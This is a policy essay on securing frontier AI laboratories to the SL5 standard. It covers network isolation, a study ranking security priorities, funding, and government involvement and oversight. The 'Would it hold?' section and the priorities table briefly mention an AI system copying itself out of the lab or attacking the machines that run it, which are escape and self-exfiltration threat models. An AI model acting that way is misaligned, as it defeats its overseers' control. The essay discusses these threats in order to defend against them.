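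A secure long-distance link would remove much of the problem. For less sensitive traffic between sites, the draft already requires two encryption devices in sequence, each from a different manufacturer. If a state had an independent 10 percent chance of breaking each device, it would have a 1 percent chance of breaking both. But a state that can recruit people at one manufacturer can probably try to do the same at the other, so the chances may not be independent. The draft leaves open whether even several such devices would be enough.

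The laboratory could instead put all its chips at one site. This would make theft harder but leave the laboratory more vulnerable to attack, because an enemy could stop its work by hitting a single place, as Iran's drones stopped work for Amazon's customers in the Gulf. The site would also need a huge power supply.

### Can it be ready in time?

Anthropic's experience suggests that isolation is difficult but may be achievable. In May 2026 the company wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity its researchers would lose, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put little work into the matching physical security, and its roadmap doesn't include a figure for the lost productivity. That figure would be very useful because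 the argument over SL5 is largely about whether a laboratory can accept slower research. The task force's leader is also building mock SL5 data centres with leading laboratories, according to her profile at MATS, a research training programme.

If SL5 takes five years from 2026, laboratories will reach it in 2031, two or three years after the task force's target. The task force hopes to gain time by preparing the slow parts now. If laboratories build shielded rooms and order suitable chips in advance, they can decide later whether to use them and will not have to start construction after a theft.

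### What experts would do first

The study by Gekker and colleagues ranks tasks across the whole of AI security. After five scoping interviews, the researchers held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored projects for importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort involved, and the researchers counted existing work on each project. They converted the five importance scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, and then calculated

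cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | Shared hub of security tools and advice |
| 2 | Sharing intelligence and incident reports | Specifications for top-level attack testing |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
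| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | More secure AI-written code | Studying how an AI might attack the machines that run it |

The two lists differ so much because the formula favours easy projects that few others have started. The hub scored only 8.75 for importance, compared with 46.89 for the deterrence strategy.

The exact order of the importance list means little. Scores for the deterrence strategy had a standard deviation of about 48, so an average over at most 14 people has a typical error of at least 48/√14, or about 13 points. The first and tenth items were only 14 points apart. The study is better evidence that experts consider all ten items important than that any one of them should come first.

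To deter theft, the United States would decide in advance how to respond, for instance with sanctions, and warn foreign governments in deliberately vaguer terms. This could be cheaper than shielding buildings. But a government can't punish a theft that nobody has discovered, so deterrence depends on how well the laboratories can detect intruders.

Two of the three authors who work for Irregular co-founded it and hold shares, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The authors declare all this, and neither company sells the top-ranked item, a government strategy. The evidence on SL5 also comes from a small group of people. Sella Nevo led RAND's study of weight theft, wrote the 2025 paper calling for a sprint to SL5 and is a senior author of the priorities study. Three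 of his co-authors are among the people Thiergart and colleagues thank for contributing to the draft standard. Agreement among these works is therefore not independent confirmation.

### Who should pay?

Gekker and colleagues argue that companies left to themselves will spend too little on protection against states, because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a $1 billion measure would prevent a theft that has a 20 percent chance of happening and would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The company won't buy the measure, because its expected saving is only $0.4 billion, although the expected saving for society as a whole is $4.4 billion. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting backdoors for use in a war, which would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime. He adds that a company falls behind its rivals if it is the only one paying for security.

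The argument is sound, but it doesn't follow that taxpayers should cover the cost. A government could instead require the same protection from every leading laboratory, so that none gains by neglecting it. Gekker and colleagues list this option alongside subsidies, tax breaks and purchasing commitments tied to verified security. It would be sensible for companies to pay for everything up to SL3, which mainly protects their own property from criminals and insiders. Public money is easier to justify above that level, provided an independent auditor has checked the protection it buys.

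Only a government can share classified warnings, run full security clearances or use its intelligence services' attack methods to test an AI laboratory's defences. Gekker and colleagues suggest starting with the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories already guard nuclear materials. AI companies could use the department's secure sites, perhaps under contracts lasting more than 20 years.

### Would it hold?

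Perhaps no defence can stop a highly capable state that is determined to get in. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and the draft standard offers only security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation. An attacker with a billion dollars can try to get in through the chip maker, the builders and the staff, and only one of these attempts has to succeed.

An imperfect defence is still worth having, though. A cap that stretches a theft from a day to several months gives the defender time to find the intruder, and the stolen model may be out of date by the time the theft is complete. The same measures stop criminals and less capable states, which are far more numerous. They would also make it harder for an AI system to copy itself out of the laboratory, a threat that the draft mentions but mostly leaves to later versions. These benefits make it worth moving beyond SL2,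 although the objection is a good reason not to develop a model on the assumption that SL5 will keep it safe.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Stricter security would slow some AI safety research, because interpretability researchers would have to work inside the enclaves. It would also make a laboratory's claims harder to check. Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site manager certifies its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

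Outsiders can examine a model without taking its weights away. They could send it questions from inside the isolated network, or submit code for the laboratory to run. Anthropic's policy has a similar arrangement for documents, which applies when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out something important. At least one outside reviewer must then see a nearly complete version and publish comments, including on whether the omissions were justified. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and a trust that oversees the company must approve them. Reviewers chosen by a regulator would be more convincing, and they could hold the same clearances as the staff they question.

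### Help from the state, and control by it

A government that vets a laboratory's staff can keep out people it dislikes, and a government that owns the laboratory's building can threaten to close it. Government experts who test the laboratory's defences also learn how to get past them. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that an American administration may use security powers in a dispute over how the government can use a model.

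Refusing government help would not prevent the state from interfering with laboratories. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and separately caused two of its models to go offline, without paying for the company's security or owning its data centres. Limiting the influence that comes with the help would be more useful. An agency could tell a laboratory what it knows about an applicant and leave the hiring decision to the company. Gekker and colleagues propose independent audits, possibly through a joint government-industry board. Congress could also bar agencies from withdrawing security support to pressure a company in a dispute over its usage rules.

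An American laboratory at SL5 would be much better protected against Chinese spies, but customers abroad, such as a European ministry, would depend as much as before on decisions made in Washington.
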